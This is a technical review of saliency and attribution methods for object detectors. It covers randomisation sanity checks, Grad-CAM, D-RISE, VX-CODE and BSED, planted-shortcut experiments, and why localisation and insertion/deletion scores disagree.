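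A simpler explanation for guided backpropagation's perfect score on EfficientDet is that the detector contains no ReLUs. As Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, guided backpropagation then has nothing to modify and works like plain gradients, which had already passed the test on classifiers. The result therefore does not show that guided backpropagation works on modern detectors. Swapping the activation functions in SSD or EfficientDet and retraining would show how much of the difference between the two detectors comes from those functions.

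### Everything passes, or only EfficientDet does

The paper gives two incompatible verdicts. According to the results section, every method passes the weight test because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM all changed. According to the figure captions, however, Faster R-CNN fails, and according to the conclusion, SSD's explanations are insensitive to random weights and only EfficientDet passes both the weight test and the label test.

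The scoring rule explains part of the confusion. Padmanabhan and colleagues pass any combination that earns the extra point, and a single favourable answer is enough to earn it. A combination that did badly on five of the six criteria would score −3 and still pass. For example, a map that kept the same pattern but became a hundred times fainter would earn the point for a change in its range of values. Padmanabhan and colleagues seem to apply a stricter standard in their conclusion, but they don't define it.

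The claim about the label test can't be explained this way, because Padmanabhan and colleagues never ran that test on EfficientDet. Retraining on MS-COCO would have taken too long, so they used only a smaller version of SSD, which they had trained to find rubbish in underwater sonar images. They trained a second copy on random class labels and noisy box coordinates until its mAP50 on the training images reached 80 per cent. According to the results section, no method failed. Yet in the conclusion they report a pass on both tests only for EfficientDet, which they had put through just one.

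Even the pass for SSD is hard to interpret. The test changed the labels and the boxes together, so either could have altered the maps. In the published examples for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the peaks of the two detectors' maps differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. This may only mean that one detector's probabilities were on the flat part of their curve, where every gradient is tiny. For some objects, the maps differed only in brightness and texture.

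The experiment shows only that, for four related gradient methods and 15 images, randomising the weights changed EfficientDet's maps more clearly than the other two detectors' maps. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the image set is small and that they would need more methods before calling any detector unexplainable. They did not test any version of Grad-CAM or any masking method, which are the methods people most often adapt to explain a single box.

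### Hogan's tests of Grad-CAM

In the doctoral thesis *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, Hogan (2025) tested whether Grad-CAM maps for a YOLOv5 detector change when the detector's weights are randomised. YOLOv5 detects objects of different sizes at three layers, and Hogan made a map for the class "car" at each. He randomised the convolutional layers one after another, compared the maps by eye, and concluded that Grad-CAM passed the test.

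He seems to randomise the layers from first to last, the reverse of the original test, which makes the test much easier to pass. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, and randomising the first layers scrambles every activation that follows. The map would therefore have to change even if it did not depend on how the last layers turn activations into a decision. Starting at the output leaves the early activations intact, so the test shows whether the map depends on that decision.

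Hogan also found that the maps for the first two detection layers changed little when he randomised later layers. He does not count this against Grad-CAM, because the later layers do not affect those detections. This seems right, and it means that an unchanged map is suspicious only if the randomised weights affect the output.

He calls his second test a "data dependency test", but it involves no random labels. He added noise to drone photographs, with the most noise where the map was brightest, and ran the detector again. About 38 per cent of the original boxes no longer had a match with an IoU above 0.5, and the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by 77.52 per cent on average.

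This shows that the noise covered something the detector needed, but Hogan reports no comparison with the same amount of noise placed elsewhere. Noise placed using an edge detector's output would also cover the outlines of cars, and could easily make the object detector miss them. An explanation that merely traces outlines might therefore do well on this test, even though it would fail the label test.

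Hogan then used Grad-CAM to examine a YOLOv5 detector trained on street scenes. Some maps for vehicles highlighted the road surface, and one map for pedestrians highlighted the sky and bright reflections on a building. The most interesting map, for traffic lights, was bright mainly in the top part of the image, with a visible boundary about 220 pixels down. The bright area matched where traffic lights usually appeared in the dataset.

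The detector may have learned to look for traffic lights only at a certain height, which would be a shortcut much like the one in the toy network that learned the positions of stars and moons. Such a detector would fail when the road dips or someone mounts the camera at a different angle. Moving the same traffic light up and down in the image could confirm that the detector relies on height, but the weight test can't.

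### Why D-RISE could hardly fail

Petsiuk and colleagues report in one paragraph that D-RISE passed the weight test, because its maps became "unintelligible" after they randomised the detector. The main paper gives no pictures or similarity scores for this test and reports no label test.

The result is easy to believe because D-RISE places its masks independently of the photograph's content. A pedestrian's outline can enter the map only through the detector's responses, and it is not obvious how a detector with random weights could produce a neat silhouette. The test is more useful for D-CLOSE and other methods whose patches follow the edges in the image, because even meaningless responses could then add up to a map with a recognisable outline.

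D-RISE could still fail a numerical version of the test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on image classifiers with built-in explanations, the RISE maps kept a cosine similarity of nearly 1 to the original maps after full randomisation, even though the ranking of the patches changed and the most important ones overlapped less. The discrepancy was clearer for the classifier's built-in map, which had a cosine similarity of 0.963 but an overlap of 0.109 between the top 10 per cent of patches, about what chance would give.

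For RISE, the likely reason is the floor value that its formula gives to irrelevant pixels. Suppose a map has 100 cells, with five at 0.56 and the rest at a floor of 0.33, and a second map has the same values but a different set of five bright cells. The cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.98, but it drops to 0 once the floor is subtracted from both.

Other measures can mislead in different ways. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) defines the change in a map as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation, so a map in which every supporting region had become an opposing one would count as unchanged. Anyone reporting a pass should therefore name the measure and show some of the maps, preferably on their original scale.

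### When the map should stay similar

A poor result does not always disqualify a method either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the weight test with a test that hides parts of the image and checks whether the parts the map marks as most important affect the output most. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients on the weight test, but clearly better on the hiding test. Several versions of LRP, the technique behind L-CRP, also did better than the gradient methods on the hiding test.

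One reason is that the SSIM rewards noise. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009, two identical patches give 1. Two smooth patches that still share some structure, with a covariance of 0.02, give 0.51. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0 and give 0.01. So a program that ignored the detector and filled each map with fresh noise would get a nearly perfect score.

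Gradient maps are naturally noisy, which helps them on this test. In the detector experiment, EfficientDet's guided backpropagation maps were noisy even before the weights were randomised, so the low similarity between the maps before and after can't be attributed entirely to a change in the explanation.

The other reason is that randomising the last layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the early layers do not respond to a smooth patch of sky, no later layer can use it, whatever its weights, and a faithful map should leave the sky dark before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 classifier, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also look similar.

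This argument justifies only a limited amount of similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes a variant of LRP whose maps before and after randomising the last three layers of a VGG16 classifier had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper treats the test as only one diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. But those layers turn the network's features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on them can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another. Reporting how much the output changed alongside how much the map changed is a good way to distinguish acceptable similarity from excessive similarity.

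Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result also depends on the images and the task. Many classifier test images show a single object in the centre. A random network may respond most strongly to that object because there is nothing else to respond to, while a trained network responds to it because the object determines the class. The two maps are then similar, and both may be correct.

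To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some handwritten digits and trained a network to recognise which were incomplete. For another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. The random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on these tasks, as did plain gradients.

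Yona and Greenfeld judged only a few examples by eye, so they have not shown that guided backpropagation is generally faithful. Their main point, that the same method can pass or fail the randomisation test depending on the task, still holds. They agree that a useful map has to depend on the model, but they worry that so many methods can meet this requirement that it is little help in choosing between them.

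The problem of the single centred object should be smaller for detectors because street scenes contain many objects, but a detector's architecture can create a similar problem. Many one-stage detectors calculate a box's scores from a single grid position, so a gradient map for a pedestrian may stay near the pedestrian even after randomisation. An engineer who saw brightness around the person both before and after randomisation could not attribute it to anything the detector had learned.

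### Matching the method to the architecture

Padmanabhan and colleagues were probably right that the detector matters as well as the method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested the idea more systematically in 2026, on classifiers that sort semiconductor wafers by defect pattern. Its hypothesis is that an explanation is more faithful if it is based on the mechanism the network uses to reach a decision.

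The experiment used a method that combines the attention weights of all layers to explain a vision transformer, which moves information around the image through attention. It used Grad-CAM to explain three other networks. Removing the most important pixels reduced confidence much faster for the transformer, with an average remaining confidence of 0.21, against 0.43 to 0.53 for the others. When RISE was used for all four networks, they scored between 0.09 and 0.13, so the gap seems to come from the explanation methods rather than the networks.

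However, blurring the pixels instead of setting them to zero changed the ranking. The transformer then scored 0.69, and one of the Grad-CAM networks did best with 0.56. On photographs of manufactured products, Grad-CAM beat RISE for the three networks it suited, whereas RISE beat the attention method for the transformer. The paper therefore treats faithfulness as a property of the combination of network, explanation method and way of hiding pixels. If the same is true of detectors, evidence that a method works on Faster R-CNN does not show that it works on a detection transformer.

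The wafer experiment also produced maps that the randomisation tests would probably miss. For one network, Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. For another, it highlighted a different part of the wafer, which also changed little from image to image. Both networks had a balanced accuracy of 90 per cent, so they must have been using the defects somehow. The position of the blob evidently depends on the network's weights, so randomising them would probably move it, and these maps could pass the weight test even though they show almost nothing about where the defects are.

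### A working detector that uses the pavement

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey with a checklist for reporting such maps, calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Even a map that is informative about the object may be useless for finding shortcuts. G-CAME, for example, could probably pass both tests because its maps depend on the detector's gradients, but it would still suppress any cue far from the box.

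Both tests compare a working detector with one that has learned nothing useful. But an engineer assessing a car has to distinguish between two working detectors, one that recognises pedestrians by their bodies and one that relies partly on the pavement. Their maps may differ only in a small region near the feet. A method could easily produce different maps when all the weights are randomised and still not show that small difference.

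Yona and Greenfeld's tasks are closer to what the engineer needs because they compare networks trained to use different parts of the same images. The equivalent for detectors is to train one copy with a planted cue and another without it, then check whether their maps differ at the cue.

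## One planted square and three different answers about what the detector used

In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) planted such a cue and then explained the same detections with several methods. The resulting maps conflicted on what the detector had used.

The cue was a square just outside the upper right corner of the labelled box, and it was the same for all seven classes: aeroplane, bird, bottle, bus, dog, motorbike and sofa. About 70 per cent of the training images had the square. The other 30 per cent showed objects of the same classes with no square and no labels, so training treated these objects as background and penalised the detector for finding them. The detector was DETR, the detection transformer from 2020. Its mAP50 was 83.41 on test images with the square and 34.73 on images without it.

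For an aeroplane, Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE highlighted only the square. SSGrad-CAM++ (Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++) highlighted almost the whole box, which does not contain the square. VX-CODE, the method Yamauchi and colleagues introduced, highlighted both the aeroplane and the square. An engineer with only one of these maps could conclude that the detector relies entirely on a shortcut, that it recognises aeroplanes properly, or that it uses both the shortcut and the aeroplane.

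The accuracy figures show that the square matters. The aeroplane must matter too, because the square looks the same for every class, so the detector can't use it to distinguish an aeroplane from a sofa. The square also marks only one corner of the box, so the detector has to get the size from the object. VX-CODE's map is therefore the most complete of the three. But an incomplete map doesn't necessarily mean the method is faulty, because "what the detector used" can mean several things when there are two cues.

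### Either cue, half each, or both

Three hypothetical detectors each score 1 if they find the aeroplane with full confidence and 0 if they miss it. They differ only in how they combine the aeroplane and the square.

| | Either cue is enough | Each cue adds half | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with only the aeroplane visible | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
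| Score with only the square visible | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from hiding the square | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gain from showing only the square | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the square | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If either cue is enough, hiding the square changes nothing, but showing the square alone restores the full score. If both cues are necessary, hiding the square eliminates the detection, and showing it alone restores none of the score. So a method that hides one region at a time and a method that uncovers one region at a time can correctly give opposite results for the same detector.

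The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are regions of the image and the winnings are the detector's score f. One adds the regions to a blank image in every possible order and averages how much the score rises when region i appears:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of regions, and the sum runs over every set S of regions other than i that could already be visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those regions come before i. With two cues, there are two orders. If either cue is enough, the square adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If both are necessary, it adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. The average is 0.5 in both cases.

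The interaction measures how much two regions i and j achieve together beyond what they achieve separately:

I(i, j) = f(i and j) − f(i) − f(j) + f(neither)

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either cue is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if both are necessary. A negative interaction means the cues can replace each other, and a positive one means they work only together. In an image with more than two regions, the general definition also averages over what else is visible.

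The same ambiguity can arise with a pedestrian in place of the aeroplane and the pavement in place of the square. If either cue is enough for the detector, it will find a pedestrian in the road but may also report one on an empty pavement. If it needs both cues, it will miss everyone in the road. A map of Shapley values looks the same in both cases, although the risks are very different.

The two planted-cue experiments seem to have produced one detector of each kind. The YOLOv3 detector trained on hydrants with blue dots still found most hydrants without a dot, and could report a hydrant where there was only a dot. The DETR trained with squares is closer to needing both the object and the square, probably because its training images included unmarked objects that it had to ignore. It is not a pure case, since it kept some accuracy on unmarked images. However, average precision depends on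 how detections rank against each other, so even very low-confidence detections of unmarked objects may have contributed to the 34.73.

### How a reasonable method can leave out a necessary cue

D-RISE hides about half of the image at random, so its map should highlight both cues if the detector needs both. The repaired formula takes the average score when a cell is visible and subtracts the average when it is hidden. If each cue fills one grid cell, both cells get 0.5. But an aeroplane usually covers many cells, and the detector may not need all of them.

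Suppose the aeroplane covers ten cells and the square covers one, and the detector must see the square and any three aeroplane cells to succeed. Random masks leave at least three of the ten aeroplane cells visible 94.5 per cent of the time, so the square gets a value of 0.945. Hiding one aeroplane cell rarely makes a difference because other cells can take its place, so each gets only 0.035. The square is therefore 27 times as bright as any part of the aeroplane, although the detector needs both the square and the aeroplane. This may be why D-RISE highlighted only the square, but Yamauchi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

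A gradient method can make the opposite omission. Suppose the confidence is the smaller of two signals, 0.80 from the aeroplane and 0.95 from the square. Slightly weakening the aeroplane's signal lowers the confidence, but slightly weakening the square's does not. The gradient map therefore shows only the aeroplane, even though removing the square would eliminate the detection. Something similar could explain the SSGrad-CAM++ map, but Grad-CAM++ also uses gradients and highlighted the square, so the formula and the choice of layer must matter too.

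### The share of the image that stays visible

Even a single method can give conflicting maps under different settings. In *BSED*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023) show that D-RISE maps of the same detection change considerably with p, the share of the image that the masks leave visible. They consider this a weakness because nobody knows the right setting for a new image in advance.

In the two-cue example, the square's value in the repaired formula depends on p. If either cue is enough, the detector always succeeds when the square is visible and succeeds with probability p when it is hidden, so the square's value is 1 − p. If both cues are necessary, the value is p. With 10 per cent of the image visible, the square's value is 0.9 for the detector that needs only one cue and 0.1 for the detector that needs both. With 90 per cent visible, these values swap.

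Kuroki and Yamasaki's method, BSED, averages over several values of p so that the result doesn't depend on a single setting. Its final formula is equivalent to averaging the repaired RISE formula over evenly spaced values of p. In the example, p and 1 − p both average 0.5 over the whole range, which is the Shapley value for both detectors. BSED approximates the Shapley value because an image with 64 regions has 2⁶⁴ combinations of visible and hidden regions, or about 18 billion billion.

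Like the repaired formula, Shapley values give exactly 0 to a region that never affects the score, and they can be negative. They also add up to the full image's score minus a black image's score. BSED's approximation should roughly preserve these properties.

However, averaging the maps discards a difference that an engineer may need. Comparing a map at p = 0.1 with one at p = 0.9 would show whether the detector needs the square or can merely use it, but their average would not. In practice, p = 0.1 may leave too little of the image for the detector to find anything, so more moderate values would probably work better.

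### How VX-CODE chooses patches

VX-CODE divides the image into a grid of patches and searches for a small group that reproduces the detection. The insertion version starts with a black image, tries uncovering each patch, and keeps the one that makes the output most similar to the original detection. It then tries each remaining patch together with those it has kept, and repeats this until the whole image is visible. It measures similarity as D-RISE does, but without the objectness factor. The deletion version starts with the full image and repeatedly removes the patch whose removal lowers the similarity most.

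This search is greedy, so it makes the best choice at each step and never revises an earlier one. For a grid of 8 by 8 patches, it takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 detector runs. The search can go wrong when the detector needs two cues, because no single patch raises the similarity and the first choice is then arbitrary. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore let VX-CODE add r patches at a time. With r = 2, it can test the aeroplane and the square as a pair. In a photograph of a mug, VX-CODE found the rim and handle early with r = 2 but not with r = 1.

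Trying every pair of patches took 768 seconds per detection with DETR. Yamauchi and colleagues cut this to 96 seconds by considering only the 30 most promising patches at each step and adding patches one at a time once they had selected a tenth of the image. The maps scored about the same.

The VX-CODE paper describes earlier methods as ignoring the collective contribution of pixels, which is not quite accurate for Shapley values. When both cues are necessary, the square's Shapley value of 0.5 comes entirely from its joint effect with the aeroplane, but the value alone doesn't show that the effect is joint. VX-CODE doesn't show this directly either. Its search only maximises or minimises the similarity, which the paper then splits algebraically into individual and interaction terms.

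In the insertion version of VX-CODE, the colours show how much of the detection was still missing when each patch was added, rather than how much the patch contributed. The first patch gets the value 1, and each later patch gets 1 minus the similarity just before VX-CODE added it. If the similarity is 0.40 after the first patch, 0.41 after the second and 0.90 after the third, the patches get 1.00, 0.60 and 0.59, although the second raised the similarity by only 0.01 and the third raised it by 0.49.

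Comparing the insertion and deletion versions of VX-CODE can help distinguish the detectors in the table. If either cue is enough, insertion highlights only the first cue added, because the second doesn't increase the similarity. Deletion highlights both, because the similarity stays at 1 until both are gone. If both cues are necessary, insertion highlights both and deletion highlights only one. In a photograph of a surfboard, insertion highlighted the board and the sea around it, while deletion highlighted only the board. This suggests that the sea helps restore the detection but that removing the board is the quickest way to destroy it. An engineer who saw only the deletion map might not have noticed the sea.

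For small objects, VX-CODE does not test much of the image. If a box covers no more than a fifth of the image, VX-CODE tests only the patches whose centres lie in the box or in a margin around it. The margin is a seventh of the image's width on each side and a seventh of its height above and below, or 274 and 154 pixels on an image of 1,920 by 1,080. The planted square was close enough to every box to be tested, but VX-CODE could not have found a cue on the far side of the street. Its finest grid, 24 by 24, is also too coarse to separate a distant pedestrian from the pavement.

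### A dog under the sky and a bicycle with its rider

Yamauchi and colleagues also applied VX-CODE to two errors by a detector with no planted cue. In one photograph, the detector labelled a dog as a bird. VX-CODE highlighted both the sky and the dog's body. ODAM and SSGrad-CAM++ highlighted only the body, and D-RISE gave a noisy map. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the error to the sky, since many training photographs of birds contain sky.

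In the other photograph, the detector had found a bicycle but misplaced its box. VX-CODE highlighted the rider's face and legs. Similarly, the suggested explanation is that many training photographs of bicycles include a rider, so the detector had learned to use people to locate bicycles.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment shows only that the highlighted patches help reproduce the error from a black image. It does not show that the detector would have been right without them. Replacing the sky with a wall would test the first explanation, and painting out the rider would test the second. If the detector still called the dog a "bird" in front of the wall, the sky would be one of several sufficient cues. Yamauchi and colleagues report neither test, and they don't count how often birds appear with sky or bicycles with riders.

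The dog example also shows that what a map explains can be ambiguous. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates maps that explain one class from maps that explain why a model chose one class over another. The dog's body may well support "bird", since birds and dogs both have heads and legs, but the sky could make "bird" more likely than "dog". A map for "bird" would then differ from a map for "bird rather than dog", and the second would be more useful for finding a shortcut.

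### Does VX-CODE really explain detections better?

The paper's main evidence for VX-CODE is its insertion and deletion scores, which measure how quickly the detection returns or disappears as pixels are added or removed in order of importance. For 1,000 DETR detections on MS-COCO, VX-CODE with r = 1 had an insertion score of 0.904, where higher is better, and a deletion score of 0.053, where lower is better. The best results from other methods were 0.871 and 0.114, both from SSGrad-CAM++.

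This comparison strongly favours VX-CODE. The insertion score adds up the similarity at every step, and VX-CODE chooses each patch to maximise that similarity. It also uses a separate map for each score, one from its insertion version and one from its deletion version, while each of the other methods uses one map for both. In the two-cue example, a single order of patches may not reveal everything that two orders, each built for one score, can.

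Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, made the general point that anyone can search directly for the explanation with the best score. They tested this on a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. On a scale that combines removing and adding words, their search scored 0.720 and the best established method scored 0.649. They don't regard this as cheating, because they argue that if the score measures the quality of an explanation, there is little reason to use a method that scores worse.

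An explanation optimised for one score could do badly on others or exploit quirks of the model. Zhou and Shah found little sign of either, and their explanations also did fairly well in tests where they knew the right answer. This is some support for VX-CODE's approach, but the sentences Zhou and Shah tested had 19 words on average, and deleting words is different from blacking out most of a photograph. VX-CODE's high scores mainly confirm that its search works, and are weak evidence that its maps identify shortcuts better.

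The detector trained with squares is a more demanding test because the experimenters knew which cue they had planted. The scores below average the paper's results across the seven classes, with 50 detections per class.

| Method | Highlighted for the aeroplane | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Square | 0.71 | 0.019 |
| D-RISE | Square | 0.69 | 0.015 |
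| SSGrad-CAM++ | Almost the whole box | 0.80 | 0.045 |
| VX-CODE | Aeroplane and square | 0.87 | 0.036 |

VX-CODE did best at insertion, but D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ beat it at deletion in every class, if only by a very small margin for bottles. We would expect this if the detector needs both cues. A map that highlights only the square does very well at deletion, because removing the square quickly destroys the detection, but it does worse at insertion, because adding the square to a black image is not enough to bring the detection back. VX-CODE's loss at deletion is still surprising, since its deletion search looks for the most damaging patches. Perhaps the square sometimes straddled two patches.

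A more direct test would be to count how often each method highlights the square, the object, or both. Yamauchi and colleagues knew where every square was but report only example maps and scores, so their results don't show how often an engineer using VX-CODE would have discovered the square.

Other methods also beat VX-CODE in a few of the remaining comparisons. On PASCAL VOC, another collection of photographs, SSGrad-CAM++ had an insertion score of 0.890 for Faster R-CNN, while VX-CODE reached 0.850 even with r = 3. Visual Precision Search, which also picks patches greedily, narrowly beat VX-CODE at insertion for DETR, 0.908 to 0.900. Yamauchi and colleagues describe Visual Precision Search as essentially similar to the insertion version of VX-CODE.

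They also measured the interaction between the top five patches in each map. The average was 0.051 for VX-CODE and 0.031 for D-RISE, the next best. This supports the claim that VX-CODE picks patches that work together, although the measurement again uses the similarity that VX-CODE optimises. Both averages are small compared with the +1 for two necessary cues, so either most pairs interact weakly or redundant pairs partly cancel the positive interactions in the average.

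### What people do when the maps conflict

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared most about whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw values, which the methods calculate on different scales.

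Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, using an image classifier among other models. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001. The comparison is uneven because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked whole segments of each photograph, drawn around the objects, while the gradient methods ranked individual pixels. Two maps can highlight the same aeroplane but rank its pixels in a completely different order.

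Two attribution methods can also agree because they work in similar ways. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a simple linear model to the outputs for masked inputs, so they share many weaknesses. D-RISE and BSED both rely on masking too, so if both highlight a pedestrian, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. When the explanations disagreed, participants often preferred one because of its method's theory or recent publication (33 per cent) or because it matched their intuition (32 per cent). Of the fourteen participants who had seen such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, about a third had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were.

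The study is small and its model has seven input features, but relying on intuition would be especially risky with a detector. In the planted-square experiment, the map that covers the aeroplane looks the most sensible, and it is the one that misses the shortcut. Someone who expects a detector to recognise pedestrians by their bodies will tend to choose the map that highlights their bodies.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce disagreement by training models so that different explanation methods agree more. As with Odam-Train, this training might change a detector's maps without reducing its reliance on the pavement. *XALIGN* (2026) instead treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model and argues for tools that help people investigate the disagreement.

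Part of the disagreement is unavoidable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that no single attribution method can faithfully approximate every model's behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because they follow from different assumptions about what importance means. This is right about the maps, but whether the detector would still find the aeroplane without the square has a definite answer that doesn't depend on those assumptions.

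Following the two-cue table, an engineer can look for that answer by running the detector on four versions of a scene: with both cues, with each cue alone, and with neither. The accuracy results from the planted-square experiment cover only two of these, objects with the square and objects without it. Squares on empty backgrounds would show how often the square alone produces a false detection, and the same backgrounds without squares would provide the baseline. For a pedestrian detector, photographs of empty pavements are easy to collect, but photographs of people in the road are harder to get. Pasting people from other images onto roads would bring back the problem of unnatural edges.

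## Scoring the maps, and why the scores conflict

Photographs of people in the road are hard to collect, so most papers that compare attribution methods score the maps on ordinary images. Localisation scores measure how well a map matches the box a person drew around the object. Insertion and deletion scores measure how the detector's output changes as pixels are added or removed in the order the map ranks them. The same method can rank first on one kind of score and last on the other.

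### How the scores work

The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of each map lies inside the labelled box:

pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

If it does for 47 of 50 pedestrians, the score is 94 per cent. The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map and calculates how much of its total lies inside the box:

share inside the box = sum of values inside / sum of all values

A map whose values add up to 300 inside the box and 200 outside it scores 60 per cent.

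Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with the brightest on the map, and runs the detector after each step. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and puts the pixels back in the same order. If the detector's scores over K steps are s₀ to s_K, both measures are the area under the resulting curve:

area = (1/K) Σ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ) / 2

Suppose a street photograph has four equal parts, and the map ranks them in the order pedestrian, kerb, road, sky.

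| Parts removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score during deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector's score during insertion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The deletion score is 0.21 and the insertion score is 0.66. A lower deletion score is better, because removing the most important pixels should quickly destroy the detection. For insertion, a higher score is better. Some papers report an overall score, the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is 0.45 here.

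Insertion and deletion scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, while the share inside the box depends on their values. The earlier example map, with a value of 0.56 inside the box and 0.33 elsewhere, had a share of 8 per cent. Raising every value to the fifth power keeps the ranking, so the insertion and deletion scores stay the same, but the share rises to 43 per cent.

Truong and colleagues found something similar with D-CLOSE. The extra steps that nearly tripled its share inside the box raised its overall score, the second measure, only from 0.873 to 0.881.

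### The ODExAI benchmark

Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *ODExAI*, compared D-CLOSE, G-CAME and D-RISE on the detectors YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, using photographs from MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC. These are the results for YOLOX on MS-COCO:

| Score | D-CLOSE | G-CAME | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 87.86% | 94.31% | 86.55% |
| Share inside the box (higher is better) | 35.45% | 67.16% | 18.47% |
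| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.908 | 0.703 | 0.812 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | 0.881 | 0.644 | 0.769 |
| Seconds per map | 70.12 | 0.43 | 98.67 |

G-CAME scored best on both localisation measures but worst on insertion and deletion in all four combinations of detector and dataset. With Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO, the brightest point of its map was inside the box for 96.13 per cent of objects, but its overall score was 0.549, against 0.863 for D-CLOSE and 0.715 for D-RISE.

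Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and advise choosing a method to suit the task. Someone looking for shortcuts could easily follow that advice and choose G-CAME, which has the best localisation scores and is more than 160 times as fast as D-CLOSE. That would be a bad choice, because G-CAME's Gaussian hides any cue far from the object.

The overall score can also hide a conflict between the two metrics. For YOLOX on PASCAL VOC, D-CLOSE and D-RISE had nearly equal overall scores (0.676 and 0.672), but D-CLOSE was better at insertion (0.804 to 0.775) and D-RISE was better at deletion (0.103 to 0.128).

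Some of the benchmark's figures are hard to trace. Nguyen and colleagues report using 2,000 masks for both D-CLOSE and D-RISE. Yet their insertion and deletion scores for YOLOX on MS-COCO match those of Truong and colleagues, who used 4,000 masks for D-CLOSE and 5,000 for D-RISE. D-RISE's run time also matches, to the hundredth of a second. The two papers share an author, so the benchmark may have reused the older results. But D-RISE's share inside the box is 18.47 per cent in the benchmark and 11.17 per cent in the earlier paper, for the same detector and dataset.

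G-CAME's sparsity score also suggests that its maps are surprisingly diffuse for a method that suppresses everything far from the object. The benchmark calculates this score by rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1, then dividing its highest value by its average value. G-CAME scored 2.84 for YOLOX on MS-COCO, so a typical map has an average value of about 0.35. If 67 per cent of such a map's total value lies inside the box, the box must cover at least 24 per cent of the image, because no value exceeds 1. Most MS-COCO objects are much smaller than that. However, these figures are averages and may hide large differences between maps.

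The mix of object sizes affects all these averages. Truong and colleagues sorted the MS-COCO objects into three size groups. For D-RISE, insertion fell from 0.833 for small objects to 0.641 for large ones, while the share inside the box rose from 0.06 to 55.57 per cent. That share probably reflects little more than the size of the box. The ranking of methods can also change if they are scored on objects of different sizes. Grad-CAM's deletion score for small objects was 0.033, much better than D-CLOSE's 0.126 for large ones. A single average for a street dataset would therefore be little guide to the scores for distant pedestrians.

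### When the evidence is outside the box

Localisation scores are based on the assumption that the detector uses the object. Suppose it takes 60 per cent of its evidence for a pedestrian from the kerb outside the box and 40 per cent from the person. A faithful map puts 40 per cent of its total inside the box and scores 0.4. If the brightest point is on the kerb, the map also fails the pointing game. A program that ignores how the detector made its predictions and paints every predicted box red scores 1 whenever the prediction matches the label.

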